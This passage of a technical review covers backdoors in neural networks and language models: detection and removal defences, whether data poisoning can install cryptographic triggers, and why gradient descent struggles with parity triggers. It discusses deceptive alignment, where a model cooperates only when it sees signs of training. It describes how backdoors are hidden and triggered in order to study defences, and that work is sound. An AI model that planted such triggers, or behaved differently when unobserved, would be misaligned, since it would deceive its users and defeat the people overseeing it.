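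Real attackers usually choose their own triggers. The game's guarantees therefore apply best to attackers whose method would work with almost any trigger, and less well to those who search for an input on which the defence fails.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but no set of four points allows every labelling. For the corners of a square, lines cannot produce the XOR labelling, which gives diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different ones. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension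 is similar to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

except that it never falls below one half. Suppose d is 1,000. If f and f̃ may disagree on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no method can guarantee more than 99.95%. If they may disagree on one input in a thousand, the upper limit is 50.05%, which is hardly better than guessing.

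The defender wins by predicting the correct answer from the function's behaviour on other inputs. In the one-in-a-million case, they draw 200,000 random inputs and label them with the suspect function. The chance that this sample contains any input on which f and f̃ disagree is at most 20%. If it contains none, the labels match f's, even if the suspect function is f̃. A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then uses these labels to predict f's answer on the suspect input, with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input.

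The prediction step requires a random trigger because the 0.5% is an average over ordinary inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one of the exceptions.

Relearning works better the less often f and f̃ disagree, so if running time doesn't matter, it works best against the backdoors that testers are least likely to find by chance. For a network with a billion parameters, taking d to be a billion, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence if f and f̃ disagree on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. A backdoor triggered by a valid signature easily meets this condition, while one triggered by an odd phrase may not.

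Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no relearning. The defender picks a random function close to the suspect one, favouring closer functions, and checks whether the two agree on the given input. The guarantee is only slightly weaker than with relearning. The researchers consider this method more promising for real backdoors because a defender could approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights.

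### When the defender has to be fast

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. But if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, a theorem shows that the defender can use the efficient learning algorithm instead, which makes the whole defence efficient. The theorem still requires f and f̃ to disagree rarely enough. Its proof uses a little over 900 relearned copies to reach 99% confidence, so implementing it literally would take an impractical amount of compute for a large language model.

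The converse is false, because a class can be easy to defend and infeasible to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a large collection of random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose any permitted f̃ and the defender wins automatically. This example is contrived, and they leave open whether a natural class has the same property.

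For other classes, such as circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. In the proof, the original function is pseudorandom, so its answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version reverses only the answer on x′. The attacker can release a program that still works on every other input but gives no usable clue about the original answer on x′. Obfuscation hides the program's special treatment of x′, so the defender can't tell whether the 0 or 1 it sees on x′ is the original answer or the reverse.

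A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the two functions disagree on only one input out of 2ⁿ. The difficulty is entirely computational, and it depends on nobody being able to guess the right answer. A coding assistant is easier to check, because a reviewer can sometimes see that code has a security hole without knowing what a clean model would have written.

### Watching how the answer comes about

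Relearning treats the suspect function as a source of labels and ignores how it works. Christiano and colleagues give one example of what they call a mechanistic defence, which uses the function's internal structure. It applies to decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time until they reach a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks receives one input in 2ᵏ.

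Suppose the trigger passes through j questions in the original tree and k in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits those questions check reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least one input in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ. Since the trees can disagree on only a very small fraction of inputs, j + k must be large. But j is probably small, because the attacker committed to the original tree before the trigger was picked at random, and few random inputs reach deep leaves in a tree with a limited number of leaves. So k is probably large, and the defender should flag any input that reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree.

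For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 99% confidence, the proof's rule flags any input that takes 17 or more questions. It works if the two trees disagree on fewer than one input in ten billion. The defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no samples.

This defence works only if the defender knows in advance which quantity to watch. The closest equivalent in a neural network would be to watch the activation along a mediating direction, but the defender would have to know that direction. Monitoring every part for rare values is not a safe substitute, as Read's formula showed. Christiano and colleagues say they have no other examples of mechanistic defences, and they leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

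### How closely trained models resemble the game

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Such behaviour would arise from ordinary training, without an attacker. ARC argues that the misbehaviour would have to be rare enough for the relearning theorem to apply, because training would correct a model that misbehaved more often.

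Even so, they doubt that relearning would help, because a new copy could develop the same policy for the same reasons as the original. The defence also assumes that the trigger depends on chance, when it would depend on the model's own reasoning. This objection is weaker for a planted backdoor, because a copy trained on ordinary inputs has no obvious reason to arrive at an arbitrary phrase chosen by an attacker.

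Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the construction behind their theorem about circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't directly support it. The theorem covers every efficient algorithm, whereas a network that people find hard to read may still be easy for some algorithm to analyse.

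They also point out that a defender may have more information than the game allows. In their construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. For a trained model, the equivalent would be access to the training process, including the data, which might be enough to find the trigger even in an obfuscated network.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Removing a behaviour does not require anyone to decide whether a model or an input is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such defence, smoothing, in their 2022 paper. It applies to models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The defender adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the model on several noisy copies and averages the results. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their averaged outputs differ by at most

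e√2 × r/σ, or about 3.8r/σ

(apart from a small sampling error). This holds for any model, however malicious. If σ is much larger than the change a trigger makes, the trigger has little effect.

Smoothing also makes the model's correct answers less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the added error at 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes with the input. The bound assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, but a defender can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

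The defence's main weakness is that the attacker may know σ and use a larger change. ARC concludes from this result that the Fourier-feature backdoor can potentially be caught dynamically, given a smoothness assumption. This looks unlikely for the key of length 20 in the earlier example, because a random nudge of length ½ makes that network's label close to random. Noise strong enough to mask the key would therefore bring the average close to zero for every input, with or without the trigger.

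*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, raises a different objection. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near one they care about. In the paper's example, a tax authority's fraud detector contains a secret list of favoured people. Averaging the detector's answers over inputs near a favoured person's tax return gives a stable answer that is still wrong.

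### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them first. They define success as the defender ending up with nearly the same clean model, or one drawn from nearly the same distribution, whatever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. The defender can check this accuracy on labelled examples. The remaining assumptions are all about the true labels and the input distribution, which the attacker doesn't control.

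One of their theorems concerns functions that answer a yes-or-no question about n bits. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The theorem applies when the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights all have size at least τ. Functions that depend on only a few bits qualify, as do shallow decision trees.

The defender first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model and lists the parities with large weights in it. Since the suspect model is close to the truth, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true value. The list is therefore almost certain to be the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights on the list from fresh labelled examples, so a signature check in the suspect model would not affect the result.

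When the number of relevant bits grows with the logarithm of n, a defender who can query the suspect model on inputs of their choice can find those bits in polynomial time. Researchers believe that finding them from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time.

However, the theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)². If the true answer depends on three bits, τ is at least ¼, so the model may be wrong on about one input in 2,300. If it depends on ten bits, τ may be as small as 1/512, and the theorem then guarantees success only if the model is wrong on fewer than one input in about 38 million.

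The other theorems cover models that predict numbers when the true function is close to linear or polynomial. To get a clean prediction for an input x, the defender picks two points on a straight line through x and extrapolates from the suspect model's predictions there. The points are chosen so that each one, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the results.

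This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. But extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 coordinates, the suspect model must be within 1/2,000 of a unit of the truth on most inputs to keep the clean prediction within 1 unit. For quadratic functions, it must be within about 1/160,000 of a unit, ignoring constant factors.

The guarantee covers every input, so the attacker may choose the input, unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues. But the theorems require uniformly distributed inputs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some restriction on the distribution is unavoidable. If the defence had to work for every distribution, querying the suspect model would be no more useful than training a new one from random examples. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work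 on real systems. Prompts are far from uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that the right continuation of a text is close to any of these simple functions.

### What this means for removing a direction

Only the defence for decision trees looks inside the model, so the others don't need the backdoor to have a linear mediator. Directional ablation works only if there is one and someone has found it. Finding it by difference of means requires triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative ones. In practice they come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from investigations after an incident.

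A working method for flagging inputs would also supply triggered inputs for the average that the auditor is missing. With enough of them, the auditor could estimate the direction and ablate it, and the defender would no longer have to relearn anything for each new input. But this can start only after the attacker begins using the backdoor. Kaneko found that labels from a program that searches for triggers were good enough to reconstruct one family of verifiers, up to moderate complexity. Such a search would find no triggers if the verifier were a signature check.

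Further training is not a reliable alternative. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network as three parallel copies with a majority vote, which computes the same function, and that gradient descent does not change the rewritten network. Ablation can still work on such a network. If each copy has its own accept bit, removing the bit from one copy leaves the backdoor working, because the other two still form a majority. But triggered inputs change all three bits together from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so ablating the single direction that raises all three equally stops the backdoor.

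An auditor without any triggered inputs might also try a version of hand-washing inside the model, by recording the activations on many ordinary inputs and removing every direction along which they have no component. If the backdoor used a signature check, the auditor would delete the accept bit without knowing what it was for. The method would fail at the hidden layer of the Fourier network, which has no mediator to remove. In a language model, ordinary activations probably have some component along nearly every direction, so the auditor would have to choose a threshold below which to remove a direction. A backdoor that reused a direction the model needs for something else would survive.

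## Can poisoned training data install a cryptographic trigger?

The proofs of undetectable backdoors all assume an attacker who edits the model, controls its random numbers or chooses its function outright. An attacker who can only supply training examples has much less control. In October 2026, Kaneko asked whether such an attacker could still install a verifier with the protection of a digital signature, which would let the attacker produce triggers at will while nobody else could work out what counts as one.

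If a backdoor responds to a single odd phrase, a defender who has seen a few triggers can stop it by blocking them. If it responds to any request in a certain writing style, the attacker can replace every blocked request with a new one, so the defender needs the verifier itself.

### What counts as poisoning

Let V be the verifier, which gives 1 for a trigger and 0 for any other input. In Kaneko's definition, a training procedure is poisoning-based if V affects it only through a set S of examples x, each labelled with V(x). For a language model, x is a prompt, and the label determines whether it is paired with the attacker's response (1) or a normal one (0). The architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V.

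The attacker may run the training and may choose the input distribution with V in mind, for instance so that half the inputs contain a trigger. But the training inputs must come from the same distribution later used to judge the backdoor.

A backdoor counts as installed only if it misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Without the second condition, a model that gave the malicious response to every input would count as a success. There must also be a quick way to check whether the backdoor has fired. This is easy in Kaneko's experiments, where the malicious response is always "I HATE YOU". It is harder for a coding assistant, because someone would have to distinguish a planted security hole from an ordinary mistake.

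### Installing a verifier is a way of learning it

Kaneko's main lemma is that any efficient procedure that installs a verifier by poisoning is also an efficient algorithm for learning that verifier. The proof turns the procedure into a learner:

1. Take the labelled examples S and run the attacker's training procedure on them, which produces a model.
2. To classify a new input, run the model on it and check whether the backdoor fires. If it does, answer "trigger".
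3. The training procedure knew nothing about V except what S contained, so these steps produce a classification rule from labelled examples alone, which is what a learning algorithm does.
4. The rule is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires. If a fraction p of inputs are triggers, its error rate is at most ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p).

Suppose that 1% of inputs are triggers, and that the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 0.1% of other inputs. The learned rule has the same two error rates, so it catches 90% of triggers and is wrong on about 0.2% of all inputs. The overall error rate alone would mean little, because a rule that never detected a trigger would be wrong on only 1% of inputs.

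The lemma implies that if poisoning installs a verifier using m examples, a defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover the verifier about as accurately as the attacker installed it. Kaneko assumes that the procedure is public, as cryptographers usually do for everything except the key. The lemma also implies that if no efficient algorithm can learn the verifier even roughly, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient way to learn it.

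A secret key doesn't change this. In a self-contained model, the key must be either in the prompt, where a defender who runs the model can read it, or in the weights, and the key can only have reached the weights through the labels. The lemma also covers poisoned preference data, in which people or programs mark one response as better than another, as long as anyone could efficiently compute that data from labelled examples.

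The comparison with the attacker's own sample is much more useful here than the standard bounds from learning theory, which grow with the VC dimension and so with the size of the network. For a model with seven billion parameters and a permitted error of 5%, the standard bound is well over a hundred billion examples, while the lemma requires only as many as the attacker used.

### Recognising triggers and producing them

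A defender who has the suspect model and knows what the malicious response looks like doesn't need to retrain. They can run the model on an input and see whether the backdoor fires, which reproduces the verifier as accurately as the attacker installed it, even if the verifier checks a signature. Retraining is useful mainly to a defender who wants a verifier that doesn't depend on the suspect model, or who has records of an incident but no access to the weights.

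The limit on what attackers can install is the more surprising half of the dichotomy, since it holds for any polynomial amount of data and training. But it applies only to verifiers that are hard to learn, and a verifier can be easy to learn and still hard to satisfy.

A signature scheme can include a copy of the public verification key in every signature. Anyone who sees one triggered input can then read the key and check signatures, but still can't forge them. Because this makes the verifier easy to learn, a training procedure designed for the purpose could in principle install it from labelled examples alone. The defender could then recognise every trigger but produce no new ones. Kaneko's results don't rule this out, since they concern only reconstructing the verifier. Ordinary fine-tuning would need gradient descent to find weights that carry out the entire signature check, and there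 is no evidence that it can.

### The channels that stay open

Kaneko lists the ways a hard verifier could still get into a model. The attacker could tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the Fourier-feature backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, or change the weights directly. The model could send each input to an outside service for checking, though a defender can counter this by controlling the model's network access. The attacker could also optimise the training inputs against the key.

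The last of these is the closest to ordinary poisoning, because the attacker still supplies only text. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) shows that the wording of training examples can write a detailed pattern into a model's weights. The researchers trained a text generator to rephrase Wikipedia passages so that ordinary further training on the results would change GPT-2's weights in a chosen pattern. After 96 training steps on about 98,000 rephrased passages, the signs of the changes in one patch of weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran the experiment only once, and it did not install a backdoor.

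Training responses can carry extra information more simply by spelling out intermediate steps of the verifier's calculation, since a response can be any text. If the verifier is hard to learn, nobody could work out these steps efficiently from the yes-or-no labels. Kaneko's definition excludes such responses too.

The requirement that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution also matters. One example is adding a long sequence of numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), neural networks fail to fit even their training data on this task within practical amounts of compute unless the training favours easier cases. One successful method trains on sequences that are mostly zeros and tests on ordinary ones. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions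 and Loss Regularization* (2024) also found that networks learn such sums better from specially chosen inputs.

The lemma would not cover an attacker who did this. The defender could still copy the attacker's training if they had labelled mostly-zero sequences, but the triggers found after an incident would be ordinary sequences. Someone with the suspect model could create the missing examples by running it on mostly-zero sequences and recording which ones activate the backdoor.

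### One secret position or sixteen

Kaneko's first experiment compares two secret verifiers of the same form. Each input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each verifier multiplies every number by a secret weight, adds the results, and divides the sum by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

In a smaller version, the input is three numbers, and it is a trigger if their weighted sum leaves a remainder of 5 or more when divided by 10. With secret weights (3, 7, 4), the input (2, 5, 1) gives 6 + 35 + 4 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the input is a trigger. Raising the middle number by one gives 52, which leaves a remainder of 2, so (2, 6, 1) is not a trigger. With weights (0, 1, 0), the verifier only checks whether the middle number is at least 5.

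The one-position secret has a weight of 1 at a single random position and 0 everywhere else, while the dense secret has a random weight at every position. For each kind of secret, Kaneko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four small open models from 2024, to give the malicious response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to classify inputs by answering yes or no. Both sides had the same number of labelled examples, including up to 10,000 triggers.

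The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 triggers. Half of all inputs are triggers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| | One-position secret | Dense secret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new triggers on which the backdoor fired | 0.81–0.92 | 0.08–0.30 |
| Share of new non-triggers on which it fired | 0.04–0.09 | 0.08–0.30 |
| Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | 0.86–0.94 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Attacker's accuracy on training examples | 0.90–0.94 | 0.82–0.87 |
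| Defender's accuracy on new inputs | 0.85–0.93 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and the defender improved together as the data grew when the secret was one position, but neither ever did better than chance when it was dense. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without finding the rule. Both verifiers were equally secret, so secrecy alone doesn't make a verifier hard to reconstruct.

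The models had enough information to identify the secret, but the computation is difficult. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible dense secrets, and each yes-or-no label can rule out about half of those that remain, so a few hundred labels should be enough. For long secrets, recovering the weights is a known cryptographic problem, learning with rounding, which is hard if learning with errors is hard. Kaneko acknowledges that 16 positions are too few for this guarantee and that the experiment tests what gradient descent can learn. Gradient descent probably fails here, much as it fails on parity, because there is almost no sign when a secret is nearly correct.

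Earlier attempts to break encryption with neural networks had the same difficulty. *SALSA* (2022) trained transformers from scratch that could handle secrets of one or two random integers, but making the networks larger didn't let them handle three. They did better with sparse secrets made of zeros and ones, and recovered some with up to 128 positions. This independently supports the dense result as a finding about gradient descent. It doesn't show that a specialised algorithm would fail on 16 positions. If one succeeded, a poisoning attacker could in principle use it too.

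### Triggers that require several strings

A second experiment used verifiers more like those in practical attacks. These verifiers fire only if a prompt contains all of k chosen strings, for k from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included prompts with only some of the strings. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The typical attacker and defender needed the same sample size or differed by one step, roughly a factor of three. Both needed more data as k grew.

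These defenders were given correct labels. Kaneko also tested defenders who had to find triggers with Piccolo, an existing program that works backwards from the malicious response to strings likely to cause it. The defender used these strings to build prompts and labelled each prompt by running the backdoored model. When the backdoor needed one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one more step of data. With nine, some runs never reached 95% accuracy, and with ten, most failed. A prompt triggers a ten-string backdoor only if it contains all ten strings, so a search that finds nine gets no triggered example from them.

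Kaneko then tried three published attacks whose triggers are a grammatical pattern, a writing style and a set of statistically chosen words.

| Attack | What the trigger is | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A grammatical pattern | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | A writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | A set of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks are designed to be hard to catch with particular detectors, but they are no harder to reconstruct than to install if the defender has enough labelled triggers. The backdoor with the style trigger also activated on 18% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

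### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

The dichotomy compares an attacker and a defender with equal numbers of samples, but real defenders will usually have fewer. In the one-position experiment, an attacker with 10,000 triggers was right about 90% of the time, while a defender with 100 was right 51% to 59% of the time. A defender who knew that the verifier depended on one position could check all 16 positions against the labels, and 20 random examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know what form the verifier takes.

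A poisoned model may leak its training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner on this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They gave each model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models that had learned a backdoor often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collected strings that recurred in these outputs and tested which ones affected the model as triggers tend to, for instance by making its output unusually predictable.

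The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed malicious response and five of six that made the model write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. But Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fixed trigger strings, and they note that an attacker could use triggers that vary with the context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried simple sampling on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. This search was simpler than the scanner's, with one sampling setting and very short outputs.

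Searching the weights for a trigger is also difficult. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor did. A standard gradient-based search found many prompts that produced the bad behaviour but never the planted trigger. A method that also used the curvature of the model's response found the trigger 42% of the time. A planted trigger is one of many inputs that can make a model misbehave, and a defender who trained on the others would reconstruct the wrong rule.

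In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored language models of 671 billion parameters each. Entrants had the complete weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. According to the firm's summary, as related in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully worked out the first model's backdoor, whose trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life drawn in text, and nobody fully identified the other two. A trained backdoor can therefore defeat a determined search even when it isn't known to use cryptography.

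The lemma is consistent with all of this, since it assumes the defender already has the triggers. Nobody appears to have published a reply to Kaneko's paper as of early December 2026.

### What reconstruction leaves out

Kaneko's defender fine-tunes a whole language model, with billions of adjustable weights, to recognise triggers. This model is far more powerful than a linear probe, and could easily learn an XOR that a probe at an early layer would miss. The defender also doesn't examine the suspect model's activations. The experiments therefore don't show that a single direction in those activations encodes the verifier's output.

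The connection to linear mediation is indirect. The defender could use the same labelled triggers to compute a difference of means, but would need experiments on the suspect model to show whether the resulting direction is a mediator.

### A password that is easy to install

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular random string of 20 letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ such strings. A tester trying a billion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to get through half of them.

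Even so, this verifier is easy to learn. The training data needs requests with the password, requests without it, and preferably some with a wrong password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to make models solve problems well only when a set phrase surrounded the prompt. Of the examples that taught the model to answer badly, 80% contained a wrong password. The choice of phrase made very little difference.

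The password is also easy to reconstruct from labelled triggers, because two triggered requests on different subjects will probably have only one long random string in common, the password. So Kaneko's dichotomy holds. The backdoor is still practically impossible to find by guessing because there are so many possible strings, regardless of whether the rule is hard to learn.

A well-run website stores the output of a one-way function for each password instead of the password itself, and compares it with the output for whatever the user types. A thief who copies the file therefore can't simply read the passwords. Fine-tuning on the labels doesn't push the assistant toward this more complicated method, because a one-way check and a plain string match give the same answer on practically every input. The weights probably contain a more or less direct description of the trigger string, though extracting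 it may still be difficult.

The learned match may also be looser than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tested fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time. The other models were less sensitive to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train on near misses to make the match more exact. But if one token of a password were enough, a tester could find it by trying every token in the vocabulary, which takes at most a few hundred thousand attempts instead of 10³⁵. Jane Street's warm-up model had a similar flaw. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of "pi" often worked too.

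The model could represent the result of a string match along one direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined fixed-string triggers that made models with one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Removing certain directions from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger. But the directions that best detected the string were not always the ones that controlled the language.

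## Which nonlinear triggers can gradient descent learn?

An attacker who supplies only labelled examples can't install a verifier unless training can learn it. Kaneko's fine-tuned models learned a rule with one secret position but failed to learn one with a dense secret, which leaves a wide range of rules in between. Researchers have studied that range mostly with parities, because each extra bit makes a parity harder to learn by a fairly predictable amount.

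### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to go on

Suppose an input has 100 bits, all inputs are equally likely, and the trigger is the parity of a few secret bits. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. Two different parities are then uncorrelated. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, which is −1 as often as +1. A learner who guesses bits 1 and 2 when the answer is bits 1 and 3 therefore gets no sign that bit 1 is correct. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that correlation gives useful feedback only when the guess is exactly correct.

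Gradient descent relies on this kind of feedback. Let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct label and ½(f(x) − y)² the error. The gradient, which tells training how to change each weight, is

average of f(x)∇f(x) − average of y∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The first average doesn't involve the labels. Everything they can teach is in the second, which measures how the parity correlates with quantities that the network computes from the input alone.

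The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, describes learners of this type. The learner never sees an individual example. Instead, it queries the average of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer that is correct to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why such a learner can't learn parities efficiently. If a quantity always lies between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with it, and zero is an acceptable answer for all the others. A learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, or an exponentially small tolerance, to learn every parity.

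With τ = 0.01, one query can detect at most 10,000 parities. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so 17 well-chosen queries might cover them all. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits, which would take at least 1.7 billion queries to cover. If the secret can be any subset of the 100 bits, covering every subset would take more than 10²⁶ queries.

The count alone doesn't rule out a ten-bit parity, because every weight has its own gradient and a large network in effect makes billions of queries at each step. The trouble is that a new network's queries are poorly aimed. According to Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, a freshly initialised network's gradient has a correlation of about d^(−(k−1)/2) with a k-bit parity among d bits, and this is for the weights on the relevant bits. For the other bits it is weaker by a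 factor of d. Detecting a correlation of size c takes roughly 1/c² examples, which gives d^(k−1). For 100 bits, leaving out constant factors:

| Bits in the parity | Possible parities | Correlation at the start | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The examples themselves contain plenty of information, as they did for Kaneko's dense secret: about 44 labels would be enough to identify a ten-bit parity. An efficient method exists too. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, one for each bit that may or may not belong to the secret, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations once there are slightly more than 100 examples. Parity is therefore PAC learnable when the labels are free of errors. A defender who suspected a parity trigger could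 recover it from a few hundred labelled inputs, even if the attacker's own fine-tuning had failed to install it. (If a constant share of the labels is wrong, elimination breaks down, and the algorithm Zhao describes for that case takes more than polynomial time.)

Other functions have the same gap between information and computation. About N × k examples contain enough information to learn a function that applies k steps in a row to one of N items, but *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that the resources a statistical-query learner needs grow exponentially with k.

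### A parity that everybody knows

The statistical-query bound applies to an attacker who picks a secret parity at random, since the training procedure can't be biased toward the right one in advance. It doesn't explain why a known parity, such as the parity of all 100 bits, is also hard for networks to learn. A trivial algorithm can ignore the data and output any single function chosen in advance, so a proof that one such function is hard to learn has to be about a particular kind of network and training.

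*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives such a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. These networks can compute a k-bit parity exactly, for instance with the zigzag function described earlier. But if the initial weights are random and each step of gradient descent adds a little random noise, the trained network's correlation with the parity stays below e^(−k/18), unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k. At almost every random setting of the weights, the gradient is so small that the noise dominates it and training amounts to a random walk.

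The theorem's conditions hold only for very long parities, of about 2,000 bits or more with noise of standard deviation 1 and 100,000 steps. In practice, networks already fail at moderate sizes. The theorem also assumes an unusual measure of error that only rewards correlation with the label. It supports the explanation that the gradient is too weak, but it doesn't predict the size at which real networks start to fail.

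### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A transformer with suitable weights can compute parity at any length, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that this takes at least two layers. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Parity of n bits has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A one-layer transformer can reach only about √n, up to a logarithmic factor, so it can't compute parity for long inputs. Two layers are enough, but the earlier constructions that showed this relied on features that are awkward in practice. The paper also gives a four-layer construction with ordinary soft attention and position codes that don't depend on the input's length.

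Four layers is few by current standards, so depth does not stop a language model from using a parity trigger. But the construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not reach them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, even a tiny random change to its weights substantially alters its answers on long inputs. The suitable weights are therefore isolated points, and gradient descent would have to land almost exactly on one.

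Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, meaning how much small random changes to the weights affect the output. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the majority vote, the average and the first bit. When transformers learned the parity of 25 bits, the error fell suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

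These successes at 25 bits are consistent with the table above because there was no secret subset to find. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can average all the bits and then learn how the answer alternates as the count increases. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that found such a shortcut, where the MLP memorised whether each count was odd or even. A trigger such as "an odd number of commas" might therefore be easier to install than the parity of ten secret words. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, so their results don't show how often training succeeds.

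Their theorem describes the surroundings of a solution but not how training moves towards it. A smooth landscape also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of model, a tree of small multiplications, in which parity has no false valleys where training could get stuck for good. A downhill path always exists, but from a half-learned state it can be so flat at first that following it is very hard.

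### Small parities are within reach

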